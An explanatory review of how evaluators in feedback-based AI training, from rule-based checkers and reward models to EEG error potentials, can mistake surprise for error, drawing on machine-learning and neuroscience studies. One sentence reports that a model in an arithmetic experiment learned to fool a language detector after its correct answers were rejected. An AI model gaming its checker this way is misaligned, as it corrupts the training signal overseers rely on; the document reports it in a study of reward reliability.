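# When evaluator surprise is mistaken for agent error in feedback-based training

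## What it means to mistake surprise for error

Feedback-based training methods teach an AI system (the agent) by scoring its actions and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The scores come from an evaluator, which can be a person, another model or, in the simplest cases, a checking program. Any consistent fault in the scores can affect how the agent learns to behave. One such fault occurs when an evaluator does not expect an action that is right for the task and gives it a lower score for that reason.

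Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) produced this fault on purpose in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two language models on decimal sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a program that gave each final answer a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was not. In one version, the program also gave 0 to correct answers that contained the code for opening a displayed formula in LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics. This imitates real checkers whose rules miss a valid answer in a form the programmer did not foresee. The models stopped using the format, then kept improving at the sums and finished about as accurate as they did under a sound checker. The format was unusual only by the checker's rules, since it was the most common pattern in the models' answers when nothing penalised it.

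The update rule makes an action rarer when the checker wrongly gives it a 0. The model writes four answers to each problem, and the training algorithm gives each answer an advantage, A = (r − μ)/σ, where r is its reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the four rewards. Suppose two of the four answers are right and one of those uses the penalised format. A sound checker gives rewards of 1, 1, 0, 0, and both right answers get an advantage of +1. If a faulty checker rejects the answer in the penalised format, the rewards become 0, 1, 0, 0, and that answer gets −0.58, the same as the two wrong ones. The algorithm then lowers the probability of everything in the rejected answer, including its correct arithmetic.

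Checkers in ordinary use often reject correct answers. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) re-examined about 226,000 answers to mathematics problems that a popular rule-based checker had marked wrong, and found 38.5% of them correct. They counted an answer as correct only if two language models agreed that it was, and a hand check of 200 such answers found one mistake. The checker most often rejected correct answers because of differences in wording, formatting or notation. Learned graders can also reject many correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a mathematical reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers on a calibration set but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. That rate alone does not show why the model rejected them, since a grader can reject a correct answer for reasons unrelated to how unusual it is.

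### How a reaction becomes a training signal

An agent chooses actions according to its policy, which assigns a probability to each action in each situation. Training changes those probabilities. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes training with ratings, in which a person watches the agent and gives immediate feedback on each action. The algorithm can treat the rating as a reward, or as a judgement of how much better the action was than the policy's average in that situation, and in both cases approved actions become more probable.

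Many people find it easier to compare than to rate, so developers of language models often show the evaluator two outputs and ask which is better. They then fit a reward model, a model trained on human judgements to score an agent's outputs. The usual formula for the probability that the evaluator prefers output A to output B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r is the reward model's score, so a 2-point lead for A corresponds to an 88% chance that the evaluator prefers it. The agent then trains against the reward model instead of the person. Biases in the evaluators' choices can carry over into the scores, and *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces several biases of reward models to imbalances in their training data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists another common source of error, which is that an agent in training starts to produce outputs unlike any the reward model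 learned from. The same problem arises when an agent finds something new.

Some feedback-based training uses the error potential, a change in scalp-recorded brain activity after a person makes or sees an apparent error. According to *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025), this signal is attractive because it arises involuntarily, so the agent need not stop working while someone presses a button. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025) used a decoder that estimates the probability that the observer saw the robot's last action as a mistake. The reward is 0.5 minus that probability, so a decoder output of 0.9 gives a reward of −0.4, and an output of 0.2 gives 0.3. They multiplied this reward by a weight and added it to the reward from the task itself.

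### Error, surprise and novelty

An error is an action that is worse for the task than an available alternative, whether or not anyone expected it. A mock rescue exercise in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) shows how wrong an observer's impression of error can be. A robot inside a damaged building had the current map, and the human commander outside had the old one. The robot's best routes could look wasteful to the commander because rubble had closed some passages and opened others. Those routes had an average plan cost of 5.5 (lower is better), while routes that looked best on the commander's map averaged 16, though the two sets did not cover all the same maps. The study involved no training, but a commander who rewarded the expected routes would have been reinforcing worse ones.

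Predictability can still be worth having. Researchers in robot planning call closeness to the observer's expectations "explicability", and *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) treats it as a desirable property of robots that work with people. When predictability matters, an unexpected route is a real drawback, and the task definition should account for it. The mistake is to penalize unexpected behavior when the task doesn't require predictability.

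Surprise measures how improbable an action was under the evaluator's expectations:

S(a) = −ln p(a)

Here p(a) is the probability that the evaluator gave to action a before seeing it. An action with p = 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69, and one with p = 0.01 has a surprise of 4.61. The formula includes neither the task nor the agent's own policy. An agent may choose an action 90% of the time even though its evaluator gave that action a probability of 1%.

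This definition, called Shannon surprise, is one of 18 that Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022) compare in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*. The choice of definition often makes no practical difference, since two measures that always rise and fall together explain any set of reactions equally well. It does matter when many options are acceptable. If an evaluator thinks a hundred opening sentences are equally likely, each has a surprise of 4.61, yet none would surprise anybody, a weakness that *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) points out. One fix is to subtract the surprise of the most expected action. Each of the hundred openings then scores 0, while an action with p = 0.01 still scores 3.91 if the most expected action had p = 0.5.

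Novelty is how little an action resembles anything seen before. In *Novelty or Surprise?*, Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013) explain that an observer has to consult memory to detect novelty and an expectation to detect surprise. In *Novelty is not surprise*, Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021) give the example of a kitchen whose fridge has gone for repair. The empty space is novel but unsurprising to someone who knew about the repair. In their experiment, where people moved between 11 images, they measured the novelty of an image as −ln[(C + 1)/(t + 11)], where C is the number of times the person had met it and t is the number of steps so far. An image met five times has a novelty of 0.98 after five steps and 4.44 after 500, regardless of what the person expected to see next.

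Something familiar can also be surprising. Chess teachers often see beginners make a particular blunder, but would be shocked to see a grandmaster make it. So an evaluator may dislike an odd strategy because they have never seen it before, or because they didn't expect it in this situation. Warning them beforehand should help only in the second case.

### Four kinds of action

An agent's action can be expected or unexpected, and either kind can be correct or incorrect. An error detector penalises actions that are worse for the task, whereas a surprise detector penalises any action the evaluator did not expect.

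| | Correct for the task | Incorrect for the task |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected by the evaluator** | Expected correct action: neither detector penalises it | Expected error: only the error detector penalises it |
| **Not expected by the evaluator** | Correct surprise: only the surprise detector penalises it | Unexpected error: both detectors penalise it |

AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol in 2016, which some commentators first took for a mistake, is the best-known candidate for a surprising action that was correct. Errors can also match what evaluators expect to see. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) cites the example of a simulated robot hand that hovered between the camera and a ball. Evaluators watching the video sometimes believed they saw the grasp they expected, and rated the behavior well.

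Suppose a researcher tests a feedback signal on 80 expected correct actions and 20 unexpected errors. An error detector would classify all 100 correctly, but so would a surprise detector, because the same 20 actions are both unexpected and incorrect. No statistical method could tell the two apart from these trials, or from ten thousand more of the same kind. Adding ten correct but unexpected actions would distinguish them, because the error detector would accept all ten and the surprise detector would flag all ten as errors. The surprise detector would still be right on 100 of the 110 trials, so its overall score would hide the problem. If correct surprises made up one trial in a hundred, it could be 99% accurate while misclassifying every one of them.

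We would also expect to collect lopsided data like this by default. A competent evaluator mostly expects correct actions, so mistakes mostly come as surprises. Text follows a similar pattern. According to research collected in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), human writing is often hard for a language model to predict without being any worse for it, but text that a model generates by deliberately sampling improbable words tends to be incoherent. Surprise is therefore a useful clue to error, and an evaluator who relied entirely on it could look reliable for a long time.

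### Better or worse than expected

Suppose a supervisor expects a delivery robot to take ten minutes, but it finds a new route and takes six. The signed prediction error, which is positive when the result is better than expected and negative when it is worse, is +4. If the trip had taken fourteen minutes, the signed error would have been −4. The unsigned prediction error is 4 for both trips because it measures only the size of the mismatch.

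Using the signed error as the reward gives the robot points for the shortcut and takes them away for the detour, while using the unsigned error as a penalty takes away 4 points for either. The two schemes differ only on the shortcut, where the unsigned penalty grows with the size of the improvement. Under that penalty, the robot scores highest by taking exactly ten minutes.

A signed signal can also be wrong. If the supervisor misreads the map and mistakes the shortcut for a detour, the signed error is negative, but showing the supervisor a clock would correct this misjudgement of value. The unsigned penalty applies to the shortcut even when the supervisor can see that the robot arrived early, and in that sense it penalises improvement itself.

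The brain has both unsigned and signed error signals. *Asymmetric coding of reward prediction errors* describes recordings from inside the human brain in which populations of neurons that respond to the size of a mismatch are intermixed with others that respond specifically to good or to bad outcomes. According to *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond*, the unsigned error controls how fast a person learns, and the signed error indicates whether the outcome was better or worse than expected. An engineer who uses the unsigned error as a reward is treating a signal about how much to learn as a judgment about what to do. This mistake is easy to make with scalp recordings. Hoy, Steiner and Knight (2021), in *Single-trial modeling separates multiple overlapping prediction errors during reward processing*, found an effect that seemed to track whether outcomes were better or worse than expected,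 but when they analysed good and bad outcomes separately, they found that it consisted of two overlapping unsigned responses.

### Three claims that need different evidence

People who worry about surprise in feedback may be asserting any of three things: that feedback responds to surprise, that it responds to surprise instead of error, or that this harms what the agent learns. A simple model keeps the first two apart. Let F be the penalty the evaluator gives, S the surprise of the action, and E equal to 1 for an error and 0 otherwise:

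F = b₀ + b_S·S + b_E·E

Feedback responds to surprise if b_S is above zero. Varying what evaluators expect while holding the quality of the action fixed is enough to test this. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), people judged the same behaviour differently depending on how well the agent had behaved before. This is evidence that expectations of some kind matter, but the effect looks more like a signed comparison with past behaviour than a reaction to surprise itself.

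The claim that feedback responds to surprise instead of error also requires b_E to be near zero, and nobody can estimate b_E separately without actions from off the diagonal of the table. It is a much stronger claim, and the problem can occur even if it is false. If b_S = 1 and b_E = 2, for example, the evaluator does react to errors. But a correct action with p = 0.01 receives a penalty of 4.61 above the baseline, while an error with p = 0.5 receives 2.69, so the evaluator gives the wrong action the better mark.

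The equation does not include harm to learning. Showing such harm requires training one agent on the suspect feedback and another on sound feedback, then comparing them with an outcome check, a test of correctness that does not depend on the evaluator's reaction. The arithmetic experiment meets that standard, and its result is mostly reassuring, because the models lost a format and some time. They recovered even when Egashira and colleagues rejected every correct answer in English. One model switched to Chinese, and the other learned to fool the language detector. Rewarding wrong answers did more lasting damage. When any answer containing the word "python" earned full marks, accuracy fell almost to zero.

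Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found that recovering wrongly rejected answers raised their models' pass rates by up to 10% on mathematics benchmarks. The difference probably depends on what alternatives the models had. The supply of sums was endless, and a plain format was easy to adopt. Xu and colleagues trained on 5,000 hard problems. Early in training, their checker found no correct attempt at half of them, while the language-model judges found none at 35%. If every attempt at a problem scores 0, every advantage is 0, so the model learns nothing from that problem even when one of the attempts was right.

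## Testing whether a brain signal marks errors or surprises

Researchers named the error potential after the mistakes that seemed to cause it. Mistakes are rare on easy tasks, so in most experiments, as in the test with 80 expected correct actions and 20 unexpected errors, the signal could have marked either errors or surprises. Since the early 2010s, several laboratories have tried to separate the two by making correct actions the surprising ones.

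### Three dips in voltage

Electrodes on the scalp continuously record the brain's electrical activity, and the response to any one event is small compared with the rest of the signal. Researchers therefore repeat the event many times, line up the recordings and average them, so that the unrelated activity largely cancels out.

When people press a wrong button, their averaged EEG shows a dip in voltage, called the error-related negativity, that peaks within about 100 milliseconds of the press. It is strongest over the frontocentral scalp, on the midline just forward of the crown, and probably comes from the anterior cingulate cortex or nearby areas on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. People who watch somebody else make the mistake show a similar dip, the observer error-related negativity. Albrecht and Bellebaum (2020), in *Effects of trait empathy and expectation on the processing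 of observed actions*, describe it as smaller and later, peaking 130 to 300 milliseconds after the observed action, depending on the task. Some delay makes sense because observers must see the action before reacting to it.

The feedback-related negativity follows feedback about the outcome of a choice, typically negative feedback. It appears over much the same part of the scalp, 200 to 300 milliseconds after the feedback according to *Human in the collaborative loop*.

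Engineers tend to group all of these under the name "error potential". *Error-related potentials* (Pires, Castelo-Branco and colleagues, 2022) lists four types, which arise when people respond, receive feedback, observe someone else or operate a device through a brain-computer interface. It describes error potentials in general as responses to wrong actions, but defines the brain-computer type by feedback that "is not the expected one", which is ambiguous between error and surprise. A person who trains a robot by watching it would mostly produce the observer type, so the experiments on observers matter most here.

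### A signed theory and an unsigned one

Two theories of these signals predict different responses to an unexpected success. Albrecht and Bellebaum (2023) compare them in *Slip or fallacy*. Holroyd and Coles proposed in 2002 that the negativity is a learning signal, a signed prediction error that is largest when outcomes are worse than expected. Their proposal draws on evidence that many dopamine neurons fire more when an outcome is better than expected and less when it is worse, and that these neurons connect to the anterior cingulate. Alexander and Brown proposed in 2011 that the medial frontal cortex learns which outcomes usually follow which actions and responds whenever the prediction fails. In their predicted response-outcome model, the signal is unsigned, so an unexpected success can produce as large a response as an unexpected failure.

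For example, if a correct action scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, an observer who sees an 80% chance of a correct action expects an average score of 0.8. An observer who sees an 80% chance of an error expects 0.2.

| What the observer sees | Signed prediction error | Unsigned prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Expected correct action | 1 − 0.8 = +0.2 | 0.2 |
| Unexpected error | 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 | 0.8 |
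| Expected error | 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Correct surprise | 1 − 0.2 = +0.8 | 0.8 |

The correct surprise should produce the smallest negativity of the four if Holroyd and Coles are right, and as large a response as the unexpected error if Alexander and Brown are right.

The table assumes that the observer can see that the surprising action was correct. If an observer mistakes a good but odd move for a blunder, they score it 0 where they expected 0.8, and both theories predict an error response. The theories make different predictions only for successes that the observer recognises as successes. The experiments below use such successes, so they can show whether the signal would penalise an agent for doing well when the observer knows the right answer, but not how often observers fail to recognise a good move.

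### The shell game

In *Mediofrontal event‐related potentials following observed actions reflect an action prediction error*, Kobza and Bellebaum (2013) asked 16 people to watch a virtual player look for a ball under one of two shells. The shells changed places, and the player pointed to one of them. The observers could see where the ball was throughout, so they knew at once whether the choice was right. In some trials they expected the player to choose correctly, because the game was easy. In others the ball switched shells, which the observers could see but the player could not, so they expected the player to choose the wrong shell and a correct choice was surprising. Correct and incorrect choices were equally common in both conditions.

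Observers showed a larger frontocentral negativity after unexpected choices than after expected ones, in the time window of the observer error-related negativity. Whether the choice was correct made no difference. This is the pattern in the right-hand column of the table. Kobza and Bellebaum left open whether they were measuring the observer error-related negativity itself or a separate component that occurs at the same time.

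There is also a problem with the trick. Consider a player who last saw the ball go under the left shell and doesn't know that it has moved to the right. If this player points to the right-hand shell, the choice is correct, but it's also a mistake from the player's own point of view. Albrecht and Bellebaum compare it to someone who opens the top drawer for a spoon, unaware that the spoons have just moved there from the bottom one. An observer who follows the player's thinking may react to that slip instead of to the unlikely event. The two explanations cannot be told apart in the original game, because they agree in every condition:

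| Condition | Did the observer expect the choice? | Was it right by the player's own belief? |
|---|---|---|
| No trick, correct choice | Yes | Yes |
| No trick, wrong choice | No | No |
| Trick, wrong choice | Yes | Yes |
| Trick, correct choice | No | No |

An earlier study from the same laboratory seemed to support the objection, since people who scored higher on an empathy questionnaire had larger responses specifically in the conditions where the player made a mistake given what they believed. The researchers thought that empathy might instead help people form clear expectations about what others will do. The difference matters to a designer because, if observers react on the agent's behalf, a robot that believes something false and does the right thing by luck would trigger an error signal, while a robot that does the right thing deliberately might not.

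### Making the game harder

Albrecht and Bellebaum tried to separate the explanations in their 2020 experiment by speeding up the shells. In half of the trials each rotation took 850 milliseconds, as before, and in the other half it took 255. They told the observers that the player would have to guess more often when the shells moved fast. A guess is nearly as likely to be right as wrong, so neither choice should be very surprising on a fast trial. What counts as a mistake for the player is the same at either speed. A response to surprise should therefore weaken on fast trials, and a response to the player's own mistakes should not. (The second half of this reasoning is a little shaky, since a player who is only guessing has less of a belief to go against.)

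The experimenters recorded 38 people and analysed data from 33. On 48 trials the game stopped before the player chose, and the observers had to predict which shell the player would pick. Without this check, the experimenters could only have assumed that they had changed the observers' expectations. On slow trials, observers predicted a correct choice about 35 percentage points less often when the player was tricked than when there was no trick. On fast trials the gap was about 15 points. The manipulation worked, but unevenly, because speed had a clear effect on predictions only when there was no trick.

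The brain recordings are harder to interpret. Albrecht and Bellebaum had planned to look at a negativity between 250 and 420 milliseconds after the choice, where their laboratory had previously found the expectation effect. This time, unexpected choices drew no larger a response than expected ones at either speed. Wrong choices did draw a larger response than correct ones on fast trials (p = 0.033), but there was no reliable difference on slow trials.

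An earlier dip, which peaked at about 159 milliseconds on average, looked more promising. The researchers had not predicted an effect there, but examined it because the conditions seemed to differ in the averaged recordings. On slow trials, people with higher empathy scores had larger responses to unexpected choices, whether correct or wrong. But on fast trials without a trick, correct choices drew the larger response (p = 0.044), although they were supposed to be slightly more expected. A pure surprise signal would have been larger for wrong choices or shown no difference.

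Albrecht and Bellebaum then left out one more participant, whose data had an outsized influence, and related the early dip directly to how strongly each person had said they expected each kind of choice. The less people expected a choice, the larger the dip (p = 0.034). Expectation accounted for about 2% of the variation not already explained by other terms in the model (partial eta squared = 0.02). Once the analysis included expectation, adding empathy explained nothing further (p = 0.967). This result gives some support to the idea that empathy works through expectations, and so to the surprise reading of the shell game.

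The early dip is only weak support for the 2013 finding. The effect is small, the analysis was exploratory, and the researchers chose the time window after seeing the data. The result they had predicted did not appear in the window they had named beforehand. That failure should lower confidence in the 2013 finding at least as much as the early dip raises it.

### Knots that came out right

In *Surprisingly Correct*, Schiffer, Krause and Schubotz (2013) created correct surprises without tricking a player. They filmed an actress tying sailing, climbing and fishing knots with coloured ropes. Participants spent ten hours at home learning 16 knots, half by tying them and half by watching videos and imagining the movements. They then saw each combination of knot and colour five times. For example, a red bowline might go wrong all five times and a blue cleat hitch might come out right every time.

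In the scanner, half of the combinations changed. Some knots that had always gone wrong were now tied properly, and some that had always gone right now contained an error. The actress had no false belief, so a correct knot was correct from her point of view as well as the participants'. The participants had to count the steps in each knot, which gave them no reason to judge whether the knot was correct.

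Schiffer and colleagues had checked their method on a separate group of 18 people. These participants could not tell from the first part of a film whether an error was coming, so the actress had not revealed it in advance. After repeated viewing, they tended to predict whichever version they had seen before, although the people best at spotting errors were less swayed.

The scans of 15 people showed the unsigned pattern. In a part of the medial frontal cortex that borders the cingulate, activity was higher when the outcome was unexpected, both for correct knots (t = 2.56, threshold 1.75) and for wrong ones (t = 3.46, threshold 1.76). Schiffer and colleagues also tested a spot taken from earlier studies of errors. Both effects passed the threshold there too, though more narrowly, and errors as such had no detectable effect (t = 0.23).

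This is the clearest evidence that a correct surprise can set off the "error" area, but it has weaknesses. No effect survived correction for searching the whole brain, so the result depends on the more focused tests. The test of whether errors changed the effect of surprise gave p = 0.0512, which is too close to the usual threshold to rule out that they did, and 15 people is a small sample for showing that errors have no effect. Brain scans are also too slow to catch a dip that lasts a fraction of a second, so they can show that surprise activates the area that probably produces the observer negativity, but not that the negativity itself grows.

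Schiffer and colleagues took their spot from a 2009 study by De Bruijn and colleagues, which had located it using errors that people made or watched. In 2012 Wessel and colleagues studied unexpected events, both people's own errors and novel items unrelated to errors, and found a peak about a centimetre away on the other side of the midline. If something new activates the same region as a mistake, activity there is poor evidence that anybody has made one. The brain may still treat the two differently, because a scan adds together the activity of many neurons, and the signed and unsigned kinds are intermixed.

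Schiffer and colleagues also saw differences between wrong and correct knots in other areas, including the side of the frontal lobe and towards the back of the brain, though only with a very lenient statistical threshold. So the brain may well hold information about correctness that a decoder could use, but perhaps not in the areas where engineers have been looking.

### When errors are the common event

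The best evidence for the other view, that the signal marks errors rather than surprises, comes from an experiment in which errors were common. In *Error, rather than its probability, elicits specific electrocortical signatures*, Pezzetta, Nicolardi and Tidoni (2018) had 25 people in a virtual room watch an avatar's arm as if it were their own. The arm reached for a glass and either grasped it or missed. In most earlier studies, misses had been the rarer outcome. Pezzetta's doctoral thesis, which contains the full study, reports 70 misses and 30 successful grasps in 100 trials, the reverse of the proportions in an earlier study from the same laboratory. Nobody told the participants what to expect.

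Misses still produced the more negative response when successful grasps were the rarer outcome. If the observer negativity marked rare events, the grasps should have produced it instead. For the 23 people in the analysis, the average voltage at the frontocentral electrode was 1.76 microvolts after a miss and 3.54 after a grasp (p = 0.016). Slow rhythmic activity in the theta band (4 to 8 cycles per second), another common marker of errors, rose by about 7% after misses and fell by about 8% after grasps. The analysis used equal numbers of misses and grasps, so the higher number of misses in the experiment could not have produced the difference.

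Another signal did follow rarity. Activity in the alpha band (8 to 12 cycles per second), which usually drops when something catches a person's attention, fell by about 24% at the back of the head after the rare grasps and by only about 3% after the common misses. In the earlier study, where misses were the rare event, it had fallen more after misses. This suggests that the participants' brains had registered how often each outcome occurred, even though the frontocentral response did not vary with that frequency.

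This result refutes only the version of the surprise account in which surprise depends solely on how often something has happened during the experiment. The participants had been picking up glasses all their lives, and 20 minutes of watching an avatar miss may not have changed what they expected of a reaching arm. If they took their probabilities from the experiment, the surprise formula gives 0.36 for a miss (p = 0.7) and 1.20 for a grasp (p = 0.3). If they took them from everyday life, where perhaps one reach in a hundred fails, the miss becomes the more surprising outcome, at 4.61 compared with 0.01 for a grasp. Pezzetta and colleagues never asked the participants what they expected, so we can't tell which probabilities apply.

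Their conclusion is closer to the surprise account than their title suggests. They propose that the brain registers a deviation "from the prediction of how learned actions should correctly deploy". Such a prediction is still an expectation, although it comes from long practice and recent experience hardly changes it. An agent that reaches its goal by an unfamiliar movement could violate it without making an error. The experiment did not test this case, because every unfamiliar movement in it was also a failure.

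Some of the studies Pezzetta cites point the other way. Two experiments that showed correct and wrong actions equally often found no observer negativity, and others got conflicting results. If wrongness alone were enough to produce the response, making errors as common as successes shouldn't have removed it. Perhaps the response depends on how deeply people have learned the action. Anyone would recognize reaching for a glass and missing it as an error, but a key press in a laboratory game is wrong only under a rule that participants have just learned.

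*Sharing errors with human and non-human agents* bears on this and on whether any of these findings apply to machines. In it, Musco, Sacheli and colleagues (2025) scanned 24 people as they took turns with a partner to play two-note melodies. The same script controlled the partner whether participants thought it was a person or a computer. A coloured cue showed which note the partner should play, and in half the trials the partner played the wrong one. Wrong notes increased activity in the medial frontal cortex and several other regions even though they were as common as right ones.

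Here too, errors were no rarer than correct actions, but a wrong note broke the expectation that the cue had just set up. Musco and colleagues themselves explain the activity this way. They never had the partner play a note that was right but contrary to the cue, so their experiment can't separate error from surprise any better than the virtual-glass experiment could. (They give the error rate in Pezzetta's experiment as 80%, but it was 70%.) The active region also did not extend into the anterior cingulate, which most accounts treat as the source of the negativity.

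The comparison between human and machine partners is more informative. After a partner's error, people played their own note about 9% more slowly when the pair shared a goal, and 4% more slowly when the partner's note did not affect their points. Whether they thought the partner was human made no difference to this slowing, and the evidence favoured no difference by about four to one. A pattern classifier could tell from brain activity after an error whether the partner was supposed to be a human or a machine, with 71% accuracy, but only when the two shared a goal. People therefore seem to monitor a machine's mistakes much as they monitor a person's, and whether the mistakes affect their points matters more than who made them. But participants only half believed in the human partner, rating their belief at a median of 54.5 out of 100, which may have shrunk any difference.

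### Good news, bad news and electric shocks

In feedback experiments, unlike observation experiments, researchers can make an outcome pleasant or unpleasant without calling it correct or wrong. If a person expects a painful shock and it doesn't come, a signed signal of value should treat this like unexpected money. *Neural Activities Underlying the Feedback Express Salience Prediction Errors* (Gu, Hu and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment by Talmi and colleagues that tested this. Missing an expected reward produced a more negative response than getting an unexpected one, as the signed theory predicts. But escaping an expected shock also produced a more negative response than getting an unexpected shock, the reverse of what the theory predicts.

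Researchers call the alternative a salience prediction error, meaning the difference between how striking an event was and how striking the person expected it to be, regardless of whether it was good or bad. This differs a little from pure surprise. If delivering a shock and withholding one were equally unlikely, they would be equally surprising, yet the brain responses differed. The feedback negativity in that experiment seems to have depended on whether something happened. This signal is hardly more useful to an agent's designer than pure surprise, since it still doesn't show whether the outcome was good.

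Gu and colleagues looked for the same thing with brain scans. They told people that there was a 25% or 75% chance of winning money or receiving a shock, asked them to predict whether it would happen, and then showed the outcome. Activity in parts of the visual system, the right middle frontal gyrus and the left cingulate gyrus followed the salience pattern for both money and pain. No region followed the signed pattern. These results seem to support the unsigned account only in part, because the anterior cingulate showed no salience signal and was more active when outcomes were expected. In an earlier time-estimation experiment, Ferdinand and colleagues had found that the anterior cingulate was more active after unexpected feedback of either kind. The two results are hard to reconcile. Gu and colleagues suggest that salience signals depend on the type of reward or punishment.

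Card games allow a purer measure of surprise because anyone can work out the odds. Loued-Khenissi and Preuschoff (2020), in *Information Theoretic Characterization of Uncertainty Distinguishes Surprise From Accuracy Signals*, had people bet on whether the second of two cards drawn from a set of ten would be higher or lower than the first. Someone who bets on "higher" and then hears that the first card is a 9 has one chance in nine of winning, so a win has a surprise of −ln(1/9), or 2.20. After allowing for the money at stake, they found that surprise correlated with activity in the insula and the striatum. The insula also responded to a partner's wrong notes, so a decoder that used it to find errors could misclassify surprise as error, as could one that used the medial frontal cortex.

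People's expectations also depend on more than the odds. In *Response-based outcome predictions and confidence regulate feedback processing and learning*, Frömer, Nassar and colleagues (2021) asked 40 people to learn a hidden time interval by pressing a button when they thought it had passed. After each press, participants guessed how far off they had been and rated their confidence in that guess before seeing the feedback. Their guesses were accurate enough to be useful, and more accurate when they felt confident. Brain responses to the feedback varied with the accuracy of the guess and the person's confidence in it.

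A darts player who feels the dart slip may know it will miss before it lands. The miss is still an error, but it doesn't surprise the player. If the brain's response to feedback depends on what the person already knows, the same miss can produce a large response on one throw and hardly any on the next. Experimenters can't detect this difference by counting hits and misses, so to learn how surprising an outcome was, they have to ask the participant, as Frömer and colleagues did.

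### What a designer can infer from one response

Nearly all of these results are averages, but an agent in training acts one step at a time. In the virtual-glass experiment, the difference between misses and grasps was 1.78 microvolts. Suppose that unrelated brain activity makes the voltage vary from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 10 microvolts, an invented but plausible figure. Given one random miss and one random grasp, guessing that the more negative recording came from the miss would be right about 55% of the time. Averaging 30 trials reduces the noise to about 1.8 microvolts, roughly the size of the effect. Decoders that combine many electrodes and moments can do much better on a single trial, but they cannot distinguish two kinds of event if the brain signal is the same for both.

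Even with a perfect decoder, a detected response is evidence only that the observer noticed some mismatch, whether with the action they thought most likely, with how they have learned such actions go, or with what the agent seemed to be trying to do. For a person's own errors, the signed theory is still plausible. In *Slip or fallacy*, Albrecht and Bellebaum note that the negativity grows when a mistake matters more to the person who makes it, which fits a signal for improving performance. For observed actions, they think the unsigned model fits better, and the results from the knots and the original shell game support this view. The results from the harder shell game are too ambiguous to add much, and those from the virtual glass show that "surprise" can't just mean "rare". A designer who relies on observers should therefore assume that at least some correct but surprising actions will register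 as errors.

The absence of a response is just as ambiguous. In the original shell game, observers who expected a tricked player to choose the wrong shell had a smaller brain response when the player chose wrong than when the player chose correctly. Training an agent with that response as an error signal would penalize the correct choice more than the expected mistake.

The share of detected responses that mark real errors also depends on the agent. Suppose a decoder detects surprise perfectly but cannot distinguish errors from correct actions, and an agent's thousand actions include 60 unexpected errors and 20 unexpected correct actions. The decoder reports 80 responses, and 75% of them mark real errors. If the agent improves until it makes 20 unexpected errors and 60 unexpected correct actions, the decoder still reports 80 responses, with the same shape and size as before, but only 25%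 of them mark errors. The designer could not detect this change from the recordings alone, and would have to find out separately what the observer had expected or run an outcome check on the actions that drew a response.

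## Training an agent on brain signals

To train an agent on error potentials, researchers first record a person's brain activity while a robot or program makes planned mistakes. They use the recordings to train a decoder, convert the decoder's output into a reward, and usually add it to the task's own reward. They can mistake surprise for error at each step.

### Calibrating on staged mistakes

A decoder learns from labelled examples of brain activity after errors and after correct actions. A well-built robot makes few errors, so experimenters usually program some in. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) reviews 13 laboratory studies of people working with robots. In most of them, the robot erred at random in 20 to 35% of trials. In the rest, unexpected actions arose naturally, for example while the robot was learning.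 *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* (Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis, 2022) gives an error rate of 20 to 30% for calibration sessions, which usually take 20 to 30 minutes.

An experiment by Ehrlich and Cheng, which Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues describe, is typical. A person pressed a key to show a robot where a target was, and the robot turned its head. In 35% of trials it turned the wrong way. The robot was therefore correct only when it turned the way the person had just asked. The design had no trials in which the robot went against the instruction and was right, as might happen if the person pressed the wrong key and the robot could see the target for itself. A decoder trained on this experiment could therefore learn to detect turns that went against the instruction, rather than errors, and still get a perfect score.

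Correct surprises are also harder to stage than errors. A wrong turn can be programmed in one line of code, but a correct surprise needs a task with more than one good solution, proof that the unusual solution is good, and an observer who hasn't thought of it. The surprise wears off too, because an observer who has seen the unusual solution twenty times will expect it.

Researchers have also tested whether a decoder might respond to errors only because they are rare. *Errare machinale est* (Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán, 2014) cites two experiments that raised the error rate to 40% and 50%. The error potentials were smaller but still present, so rarity can't be the whole explanation. But as with the virtual glass, a common error can still violate an expectation, since a cursor that moves away from its target looks wrong even when it does so often.

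Akinola, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals*, calibrated their decoder differently, using a simulated robot that moved through a room at random. Every 1.5 seconds it went forward, turned left or turned right. A shortest-path algorithm worked out the best action at each step, and the researchers labelled any other action an error. A random robot would choose the best of three actions only about a third of the time, so errors were probably more common than correct actions, which weakens the link between error and rarity. However, if two routes were equally short and the algorithm returned only one of them, a robot that took the other would have its actions labelled as errors all the way to the goal.

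The choice of observers also matters. One study in the 2026 review simulated emergencies on an assembly task and recorded people who had never worked with robots. Achanccaray and colleagues point out that experienced operators might respond differently. A fast movement that an operator sees every day could easily startle a novice, and a decoder trained on novices would then learn to classify competent behaviour as a mistake.

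### What the decoder learns

After calibration, researchers filter the recordings, cut out a short stretch after each action (0.8 seconds in the navigation study) and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier can use any difference between the groups, including signs of surprise. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) describes one such sign, the P3, which is a positive peak about 300 milliseconds after an event. Researchers associate it with surprise and attention, and it is larger when the event is rarer. The positive peak of the error potential falls between 200 and 500 milliseconds, so a classifier that uses this window receives both signals.

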